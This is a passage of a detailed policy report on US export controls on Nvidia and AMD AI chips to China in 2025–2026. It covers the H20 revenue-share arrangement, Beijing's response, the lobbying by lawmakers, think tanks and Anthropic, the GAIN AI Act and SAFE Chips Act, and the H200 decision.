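The best defence under the Export Clause may be that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and a chip that travels from there to China without entering the United States is arguably not "exported from any State". The statutory ban on fees would still apply to the chip's export licence.

The government could also call the payment voluntary, but courts do not generally let officials require someone to give up a constitutional protection in return for a permit, and a company's consent cannot give BIS a power that Congress has denied it. A lawsuit would still have been difficult in practice. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue but had little wish to because they wanted the licences, and a company that has paid nothing has no money to recover.

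### What Nvidia told investors, and what it paid

Nvidia wrote in a late August securities filing, quoted by Capital Brief, that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned that any such request could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. Fortune reported Nvidia's claim that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

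On August 27, more than two weeks after the president announced a deal, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that there was still no regulation for the revenue share. Some Chinese customers had received licences over the previous few weeks, she said, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them and so had no revenue to share.

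In an interview reported in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026), Teter said he had pointed out that Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". He cited the ban on licence fees and the Constitution. Nvidia later shipped a small number of chips and, he testified, "we didn't pay any 15 percent".

His testimony makes the arrangement look less settled than it did in the August headlines. Nvidia had not publicly contradicted the president, and it got its licences. It then declined to pay until the government produced a legal basis, which did not happen for the H20. AMD sounded more willing. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the 15 percent when it shipped MI308s to China.

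### How much the government could have collected

Kress told investors that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October if the political problems eased. It left these sales out of its official forecast of $54 billion. At 15 percent, the government's share would have been

0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million

0.15 × $5 billion = $750 million

Nvidia's other figures give a wider range.

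| Basis | Sales | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales in the quarter to April 27, before the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | $690 million |
| H20 revenue Nvidia expected to lose in the quarter to July 27 | $8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Possible H20 sales in the quarter to late October | $2–5 billion | $300–750 million |
| Huang's estimate of Nvidia's whole opportunity in China in 2025 | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |

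The last row is based on Huang's description of what Nvidia could sell if Washington allowed it to offer competitive products, and is not a forecast for the H20. On the same call, he said approval of its newer Blackwell chips for China was a "real possibility". Even sales of $8 billion a quarter for a year would have brought the government only $4.8 billion. At the top of Nvidia's guidance for the autumn, the government's 15 percent share would have been $750 million, enough to cover about an hour of federal spending.

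The payment would have been bearable for Nvidia. It had already written off much of its H20 stock, so most of the money from selling those chips would have been profit. For example, an earlier sale of about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China let it reverse $180 million of the write-off. Newly made chips would have been less profitable because Nvidia would have had to pay both its suppliers and the government out of each sale.

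### Beijing turns against the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

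Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on August 5 that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. He was addressing Washington as well as Beijing. Proposals in Congress to track chips made Nvidia's assurances less convincing to Chinese customers, while giving those assurances put the company further at odds with the lawmakers.

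The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor. Members of Congress were proposing a bill to add tracking to future chips, which gave the regulator some reason for suspicion but did not show that existing H20s had tracking. On August 10, a social media account linked to Chinese state television also called the H20 neither advanced nor environmentally friendly.

Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported on August 12. Reuters reported that officials had also asked large internet companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. Because this was guidance rather than a published ban, officials could easily tighten or relax it during trade talks. The companies still wanted the H20 because it ran their existing software and Huawei could not supply enough chips.

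The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and that it had helped to prompt the guidance. Beijing had wanted for years to reduce its dependence on American chips, so it would probably have discouraged large purchases in any case. But Lutnick made that dependence harder to maintain by saying publicly that it was the purpose of the sales.

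By late August Nvidia had asked some suppliers to stop work on the H20, according to press reports. Kress told analysts that Nvidia was waiting on both governments and on its customers' decisions.

In September China's pressure on Nvidia spread beyond the H20. The country's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by violating the terms it accepted in 2020 when it bought Mellanox, a networking company. Two days later the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, the new chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the April limits. Huang said he was disappointed.

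Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter to October 26, between 1 and 2.5 percent of what Kress had said it might ship. A 15 percent share of those sales would have been about $7.5 million. Kress told investors that large orders had not materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

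## Who lobbies for tighter controls, 2025 to 2026

A large and mixed group of Americans tried to stop H20 sales to China, though Beijing did more than anyone in Washington to limit those sales in 2025. The group included senior Republicans and Democrats, former officials from both parties' administrations, several think tanks and advocacy groups, and the AI developer Anthropic. Its members agreed that China should not get the H20, but they had different reasons and wanted different rules.

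### Republicans and Democrats in Congress

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick four days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. Officials had defended the H20 as far weaker than the chips Americans could buy. Moolenaar replied that they should compare it with the chips Chinese firms could make in quantity, which it "far surpasses" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025).

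Moolenaar proposed a "floating technical benchmark" rather than a complete ban. The limit would be set just above the best chips China could make for itself, and would rise as Huawei improved. Nvidia could then keep taking customers from Huawei without giving China much better hardware. This is close to Lutnick's argument about keeping Chinese developers dependent, but with a lower limit on chip performance. On its own, though, the benchmark would restrict only the quality of each chip, so Chinese companies could still buy far more chips than Huawei could make.

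Democrats objected more to using chip controls as leverage in trade talks. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House China and Foreign Affairs committees, condemned the practice in a letter to Lutnick on July 28, 2025, the day American and Chinese negotiators began new talks in Stockholm (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025). In a separate letter, Democrats including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said the chips would improve China's AI and threaten American security.

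In the Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to make exported chips trackable. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wrote jointly to Jensen Huang before his July trip to Beijing and asked him not to meet companies that worked with the Chinese military.

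Supporting tighter controls carries little political risk for members of Congress. Voters in both parties tend to distrust the Chinese government, and Nvidia, which pays other companies to make its chips, employs few people in most districts.

### Former officials, think tanks and advocacy groups

Some of the most active campaigners used to run the policy. David Feith worked on technology and national security at the White House until April 2025 and then joined the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Tarun Chhabra held a similar job under Biden and now works for Anthropic. Both have since testified to the Senate in favour of strict controls.

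Think tanks supply much of the technical detail. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which also works on immigration and science funding, published a paper on the H20 in April 2025, and other campaigners cite its estimates of Chinese chip production. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works mainly on defence and employs several former officials. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for importing countries to uphold American controls or face strict limits on what they could buy. It also recommended technology to verify where chips are.

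Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, organises letters, endorses bills and puts public pressure on Nvidia. In August 2025, after the Justice Department announced the arrest of two people accused of smuggling AI chips to China, ARI asked whether Nvidia had known that buyers were diverting its products. The Alliance for Secure AI focuses more on public opinion. It launched in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign that tailored its messages to different political audiences, according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*.

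### The July 2025 letter

ARI also organised the best-known protest against the H20 decision, the *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (July 28, 2025). It had 20 signatories, none of them a chip company or AI developer. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and Feith. Tim Fist of IFP, Liza Tobin of CNAS, Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, and Kyle Bass, a hedge fund manager who has bet against China's currency, also signed.

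According to the letter, the H20 was not outdated because it outperformed even the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model. That is true when a chip serves few users at once, because the H20 has faster memory. But by the simple calculation used earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 simultaneous users, and at 300 users the H100 produces nearly seven times as much text.

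The calculation somewhat understates how well the H20 runs reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The chip has to keep rereading a separate record of each user's text, so serving many users together saves less, and fast memory matters more. The letter's claim was too broad, but the 2023 limits had overlooked the importance of fast memory.

The signatories also argued that every H20 sold to China used scarce components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American developers. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s that year, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were sold out for months. This was a fair objection to making more H20s but a weak one against selling Nvidia's large existing stock, since the company had already used those components.

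The letter's argument about military use relied mostly on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces adopt commercial technology. Its most specific evidence was a State Department statement that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. The signatories' claim that they "fully expect" the army to use H20s is a forecast, though a reasonable one.

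They also warned that the reversal would confuse allies and might encourage Beijing to ask for more. Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 that December, but it is unclear whether Beijing had asked for them.

The letter did not change the decision, and BIS began issuing licences within two weeks. But it put some of Trump's own former officials on record against him, which made it harder to describe the opposition as partisan. Carson later used the letter's argument about scarcity to support Banks's bill, saying that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States could not use, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*.

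### The argument for denying China chips

Supporters of tighter controls start from the claim that computing power limits how good an AI system can be. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past improvement in AI to developers using more computing power. A company with more chips can also run more experiments to find better training methods and serve more customers once it has a model.

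Chinese executives provide some of the best evidence that the controls work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. In May 2025 a Tencent vice-president, Wang Qi, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes both. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse slow progress, but these two contradicted their government, which prefers to say that the controls do not work.

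In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models led Chinese ones by "at least several months", which seems small given how many more chips American companies have. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Gaps in the controls, such as smuggling, are a plausible explanation for why Chinese models stay close, but this explanation makes it difficult to test whether the controls work, because supporters would also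 credit the controls if Chinese models fell far behind.

The next part of the argument is that China can't make enough chips itself. Feith used IFP's estimates for 2026, which convert each side's output into equivalents of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip:

62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 0.9 percent (low estimate for Huawei)

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 2.3 percent (high estimate for Huawei)

The larger number is described as American production, although factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. Huawei is also not the only Chinese chip designer. Anthropic cited a different comparison, in which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. If either estimate is roughly right, even a small share of Nvidia's output would add a lot to China's supply.

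Supporters of tighter controls argue that China would use the chips against American interests. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Feith also argued that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market is a poor measure of American success, because American chips help Chinese companies train better models and build cloud services to sell abroad.

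Anthropic argues in its paper that if Chinese developers can use American chips, Chinese companies can export more of the chips they make. Huang, by contrast, argues that if Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei will use its profits in China to expand abroad. Who is right depends partly on whether Huawei is short of factory capacity or customers. In 2025 it was short of capacity, which supports Anthropic's view. Over a longer period, guaranteed customers could help Huawei pay for more capacity, as Huang fears.

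Feith rejected the idea that export controls cause Chinese self-reliance, pointing out that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. Those examples show that China can build an industry without export controls, but they don't rule out that controls can speed one up. His better evidence was ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China has not been able to buy and has not matched.

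### Anthropic's position and its interests

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules more consistently than any other large AI developer. In March 2025, a month before the government restricted the H20, it told the White House there was an opportunity to "close this loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It also wanted other countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

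Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, became blunter after Trump approved the H200. In January 2026 he said that selling such chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic that July, he opposed selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Anthropic said in its May paper that tighter rules might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also give developers more time for safety work.

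Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter controls, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with Chinese buyers for chips. In May 2025 Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

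That exchange began with Anthropic's stories of smugglers hiding chips in a false pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Customs officers had reported both cases, but the smuggled goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards. Much stronger evidence of large-scale smuggling came later. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China.

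Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not simply protecting its business. Amodei opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though he said the ban would shield American AI companies from competition. Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted, so attacking Nvidia's chip sales is risky. But a ban on Chinese models would affect only the American market, whereas a shortage of chips weakens Chinese developers everywhere. Anthropic's beliefs and its commercial interests both favor tighter chip controls, and its public statements cannot show which matters more.

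Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised Anthropic's reasoning in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic treats the next two years as decisive, and Ding pointed out that Amodei had previously given an earlier date for transformative AI. He also argued that armies and economies take decades to absorb a technology like electricity, so a country with the best model might not quickly gain much power from it. If AI's main effects are more than ten years away, controls bring less benefit and China has more time to build its own chip industry.

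Models have improved very quickly, so Ding's doubts about dates are less persuasive than his point about adoption. An army still has to test a new system, train people to use it and change how they work. AI could speed up some of that, but Anthropic's claim that a government could field new capabilities "in weeks, not years" is much stronger than its case requires. Controls would still be worthwhile if adoption took five years and China remained short of chips throughout.

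### "Doomers" and China hawks

Nvidia has also attacked the people behind the proposals. In September 2025 it ran a lobbying campaign that presented Republican-sponsored limits as the work of left-wing "AI doomers", according to The New York Times' *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging* (2025). "Doomers" is a hostile label for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. In July 2026 Huang was still warning Washington about "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

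The charge has some basis. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. It gave CNAS about $5.1 million for AI policy work under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND and has links to effective altruism, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

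A think tank funded by people worried about AI may support some policies for other reasons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), for example, received $9.3 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, whose *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023) lists the grants under innovation policy. Concern about AI also doesn't always lead to support for chip controls. Ding argues that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

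The charge fits the Republicans badly. The first Trump administration was pressing the Dutch to block ASML's sale in 2018, well before most politicians had heard of AI doomers. Cass argued about trade and industry and did not mention AI catastrophe. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* quotes him as saying that American executives had handed technology to China in the hope of a lasting place in its market and "were duped, and then discarded".

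Huang worsened his relations with this group in September 2025, when he said on a podcast that being called a China hawk was "a badge of shame". The Vandenberg Coalition, a conservative foreign policy group, replied that it was proud of the label. Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has called Huang "an agent of influence" for the Chinese Communist Party, but said there was no evidence that Huang was a foreign agent.

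Right-wing influencers also posted attacks on a bill that would give Congress a say over chip exports. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that those taking money for their posts should be embarrassed. The publication Transformer found no evidence that Nvidia was involved.

*Steven Adler reports that Nvidia is attempting to stifle* excerpts an article in which Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described think-tank staff who favoured controls and feared that Nvidia would try to get them fired or plant hostile stories about them. He acknowledged that there was "no smoking gun". He had also heard that other big AI companies disagreed with Nvidia's position but kept quiet because speaking out could damage their businesses. If so, more AI developers support tighter controls than Anthropic's prominence suggests.

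## The fight over the GAIN AI Act, September to December 2025

In the autumn of 2025, China hawks in Congress tried to use the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Their measure, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, would have made Nvidia and AMD offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October. Microsoft and Amazon supported it even though they are among Nvidia's largest customers. But the White House sided with Nvidia, and negotiators left the measure out of the final bill.

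### What the bill required

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted the measure as an amendment on September 2. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another arms-embargoed country would have to certify that:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and given them preference;
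- it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one;
- it did not foresee the sale causing such a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not giving foreign customers better prices or terms.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification, and could still have refused one with it. The amendment also included a non-binding recommendation that the Commerce Department deny all licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. If the department had followed it, the offer to American buyers would have mattered only for weaker chips such as the H20. The amendment covered the H20 because the chip's memory bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes per second, exceeded the limit of 1,400 that the government had set for Nvidia in April and that the amendment also used.

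The sponsors revised the text in the autumn. The September version would have made sellers reveal the price and quantity of each deal. U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate bill of November 6, let sellers keep customers' names, prices and delivery dates confidential. It also defined what counts as a backlog and excluded chips not meant for data centres.

### How one sale would have worked

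Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese internet company under the November text. It would first publish a notice inviting American buyers to ask for the chips, then wait at least 15 business days. A start-up might ask for 2,500 and a university for 500. Nvidia would have to put both ahead of the Chinese customer, and each would have another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase. After about six weeks, Nvidia would have 7,000 chips left for China, or more if an American buyer had dropped out.

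Nvidia would also have to check its order book for a backlog, meaning a documented American order of any size that it could not fill within normal delivery times. The order could be for any comparable chip that used a similar production process or similar supplies. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, so one overdue American order for H100s could have stopped the whole H20 sale, even if the H20s were already in a warehouse and no American buyer wanted them.

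Nvidia would then have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing critical production capacity for American buyers in the next 12 months. BIS and the other departments would then still review the licence application as usual. The offer to American buyers gave the bill its appeal, but the backlog test would have restricted sales much more.

### The Senate passes it

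The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on October 9. The act was part of a package of "noncontroversial amendments", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted it. Banks had promoted the act to Trump's supporters on Steve Bannon's podcast as "simply an American first amendment".

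On September 8, 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group with 80 member companies, complained to congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act would complicate licensing and impose burdens on American chip companies that their Chinese competitors would not face. ITI wanted Congress to first give the Bureau of Industry and Security enough resources to enforce the existing controls, and it supported the administration's request for another $122 million for the bureau (ITI, 2025).

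That month, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the measure would undermine the plan to sell American chips widely and conflict with recent agreements on sales to China.

Supporters had Nvidia's B30A in mind as well as the H20. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a version of its Blackwell chips for China, and that it would be more powerful than the H100. The House's defence bill had no matching provision, so the GAIN AI Act would survive only if negotiators from both chambers agreed to keep it.

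### Why Microsoft and Amazon backed it

In mid-November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in supporting the bill. Anthropic supported it too, while Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

The simplest explanation is that the cloud companies wanted to get chips before their Chinese rivals, but executives at Microsoft and Amazon had just told investors that chips were not their main problem. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on October 29 that the company had been "short the space or the power" for its chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the next day that the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips.

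Under the revised bill, they could qualify as "trusted United States persons", who would be exempt from existing licence requirements when they shipped chips to countries outside the embargoed group, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, pass annual audits or attestations, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and have no more than 10 percent ownership from countries of concern.

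This was close to Microsoft's February request for security standards without quantity limits. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them in Malaysia, compared with 70,000 under the AI Diffusion Rule.

The September amendment had no such exemption, and Amazon and Microsoft liked the later changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The timing suggests that the exemption was a large part of the appeal, although both companies would also have benefited if Chinese cloud companies got fewer chips. Amazon had less reason than most Nvidia customers to protect Nvidia's sales, since it designs competing AI chips.

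### Was there a shortage?

Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers to serve anyone else, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. In September, Nvidia also attacked "AI doomers" for promoting such limits.

The company's own statements to investors seemed to contradict the first argument. On August 27, Jensen Huang had told them, "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) quoted him in a letter to senators that Oren Cass of American Compass also signed. The signatories added that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that some analysts expected advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. They argued that if there was no shortage, Nvidia could easily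 serve its American customers and then sell to China.

"Sold out" does not quite prove that American customers were losing chips to China, though. A company can sell its whole output months in advance and still deliver every order on the agreed date, and so have no backlog under the November definition. The September text did not define a backlog, so officials could have counted any American customer in the queue as a backlog.

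Hood's and Jassy's remarks support Nvidia, but they cover only two of its largest customers. Start-ups and universities have much less bargaining power and were more likely to be waiting for chips. But few of them would have wanted an H20, since American buyers could legally order better chips. They would have gained mainly if Nvidia had made more of those better chips instead of new H20s.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) made a more careful case against the bill. A Chinese buyer would know that an American could take the chips after weeks of negotiation, so it would offer less or go elsewhere. Foreign chipmakers could also use the public notices against American ones in their own negotiations. Brookings also objected to the 12-month forecast, because a delay at a contract factory could create a backlog that nobody had expected, and regulators might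 decide afterwards that the seller should have foreseen it. (Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, so its criticism went against two of its funders.)

The point about forecasts is the strongest of these, although the November text judged sellers only by what they could reasonably foresee from the information they had. The confidentiality terms had already weakened the complaint about public notices. If an American bought the chips, Nvidia would not necessarily have lost money. In the House version, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), American buyers had to accept the terms on offer. The revised Senate text did not mention price at that point, which left a gap for BIS to fill.

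Nvidia's warning about competition worldwide fitted the September text better than the November one. The amendment as submitted required a licence for sales to any country outside three official lists of US partners, though the certification applied only to arms-embargoed countries and countries hosting their military or intelligence facilities. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the measure to the AI Diffusion Rule. By November the sponsors had limited the new licence requirement to embargoed countries and companies based there, and the exemption for trusted companies would have made many other exports easier.

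Huang went further than CSIS in December, saying the act was "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That claim is hard to defend, because the Diffusion Rule set quotas for most of the world's countries, while the GAIN AI Act's main restrictions fell on China, where Nvidia was then selling very little. The restrictions did threaten the Chinese business that Huang hoped to win back.

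### The White House joins in

On October 30, Trump said he had discussed China's access to Nvidia's processors with President Xi Jinping. Hours later, John Moolenaar unveiled the House bill, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025) reported. He called it "an America First Chip Policy in action".

Despite the slogan, the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's dealings with Congress, had joined Sacks in opposing the measure by November 19. Until then, Republicans could treat his objections as one adviser's view. Four unnamed sources told Axios that officials were calling important lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Axios now put the measure's chances of inclusion at "slim to none".

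*The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025) called the reported lobbying one of the "more baffling policy reversals" of Trump's second term. The lobbying was less surprising given what officials had said about the H20 in July. The administration wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips, so it had little reason to support a law that would delay the sales.

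On December 3 Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). He also said Nvidia could not keep selling weakened chips to China because "they won't accept that". This was a change from the H20 approach, made while the White House was deciding whether to allow the more powerful H200.

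When reporters asked Trump whether he had told Huang which chips Nvidia could sell to China, he replied, "He knows," according to The Star's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang after discussion about export controls* (2025). Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the senators' meeting with Huang "very healthy". John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped it, saying he did not consider Huang an objective source on whether to sell chips to China. The organisers left out the Democrats, including Warren, who accused Huang of lobbying Republicans in secret and asked him to testify in public. Huang declined her invitation to a hearing the following year, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*.

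The visit probably came too late to decide the matter. At 12:50 p.m. Washington time that day, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the defence bill. *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025), which reported what Rounds said about the meeting, appeared on Bloomberg almost two and a half hours later.

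The White House calls in November are a better explanation. Nvidia may still deserve much of the credit, because Huang had spent months persuading officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. His influence had limits, though. Officials had rejected his request for Trump to discuss chip sales with Xi, according to Axios. Huang and Sacks wanted the same outcome on the GAIN AI Act, so it is hard to tell how much difference Nvidia's lobbying made.

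### Out of the defence bill

Leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees negotiated the final defence bill among themselves and released it on December 8. The House approved it by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and Trump signed it on December 18. Because the negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of their draft, its opponents never had to vote against it in public.

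China hawks did get new limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which Warren welcomed as "an important step", MeriTalk reported. Microsoft and Amazon got neither priority in buying chips nor the licence exemption.

### The SAFE Chips Act

On December 4, the day after Huang's visit, six senators introduced a simpler bill. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, led the group, which included Tom Cotton. The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), short for Secure and Feasible Exports, would require the Commerce Department to deny every licence for advanced data-centre chips going to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies headquartered in those countries.

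The sponsors set the limits just above the H20. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second and its link speed 900, so

4,000 + 900 = 4,900

The bill set a limit of 5,000 for the two combined and 4,100 for memory alone. The H20 was therefore within both limits, while the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, was far above the limit on computing power.

| | GAIN AI Act, September | GAIN AI Act, November (Senate) | SAFE Chips Act |
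|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of covered chips to China | Possible with certification and a licence | Possible with certification and a licence | Forbidden |
| Memory bandwidth limit (GB/s) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4,100 |
| Covers the H20? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licence exemption for trusted US companies abroad | No | Yes | No |

The Commerce Department could not change the limits for 30 months. To change them after that, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee and would have to brief Congress 30 days before publishing the change. The briefing would have to cover how the resulting sales would help leading Chinese AI companies and affect China's military and cyber capabilities.

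Ricketts presented the bill as support for the president. He said it would put "President Trump's current AI chip limitations" into law (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). The bill would also have stopped Trump from relaxing those limits for most of his remaining term. Four days later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which the bill would have forbidden.

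## H200 sales to China, December 2025 to autumn 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Unlike the earlier 15 percent deal, this one led to a published rule and a working way to collect the fee. But Beijing blocked or limited most purchases, and Nvidia did not report substantial sales until the quarter that ended October 25, 2026. By mid-November, the company had stopped shipping the chips.

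### The decision and its critics

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social after weeks of discussion with advisers. He said President Xi Jinping had responded favourably and that only "approved customers" would get the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). According to JD Supra, AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms.

Trump's reasons were mostly economic. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", in remarks quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Taxpayers stood to gain from the fee, but the claim about manufacturing is weak because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in an agency press release that controlled sales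 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

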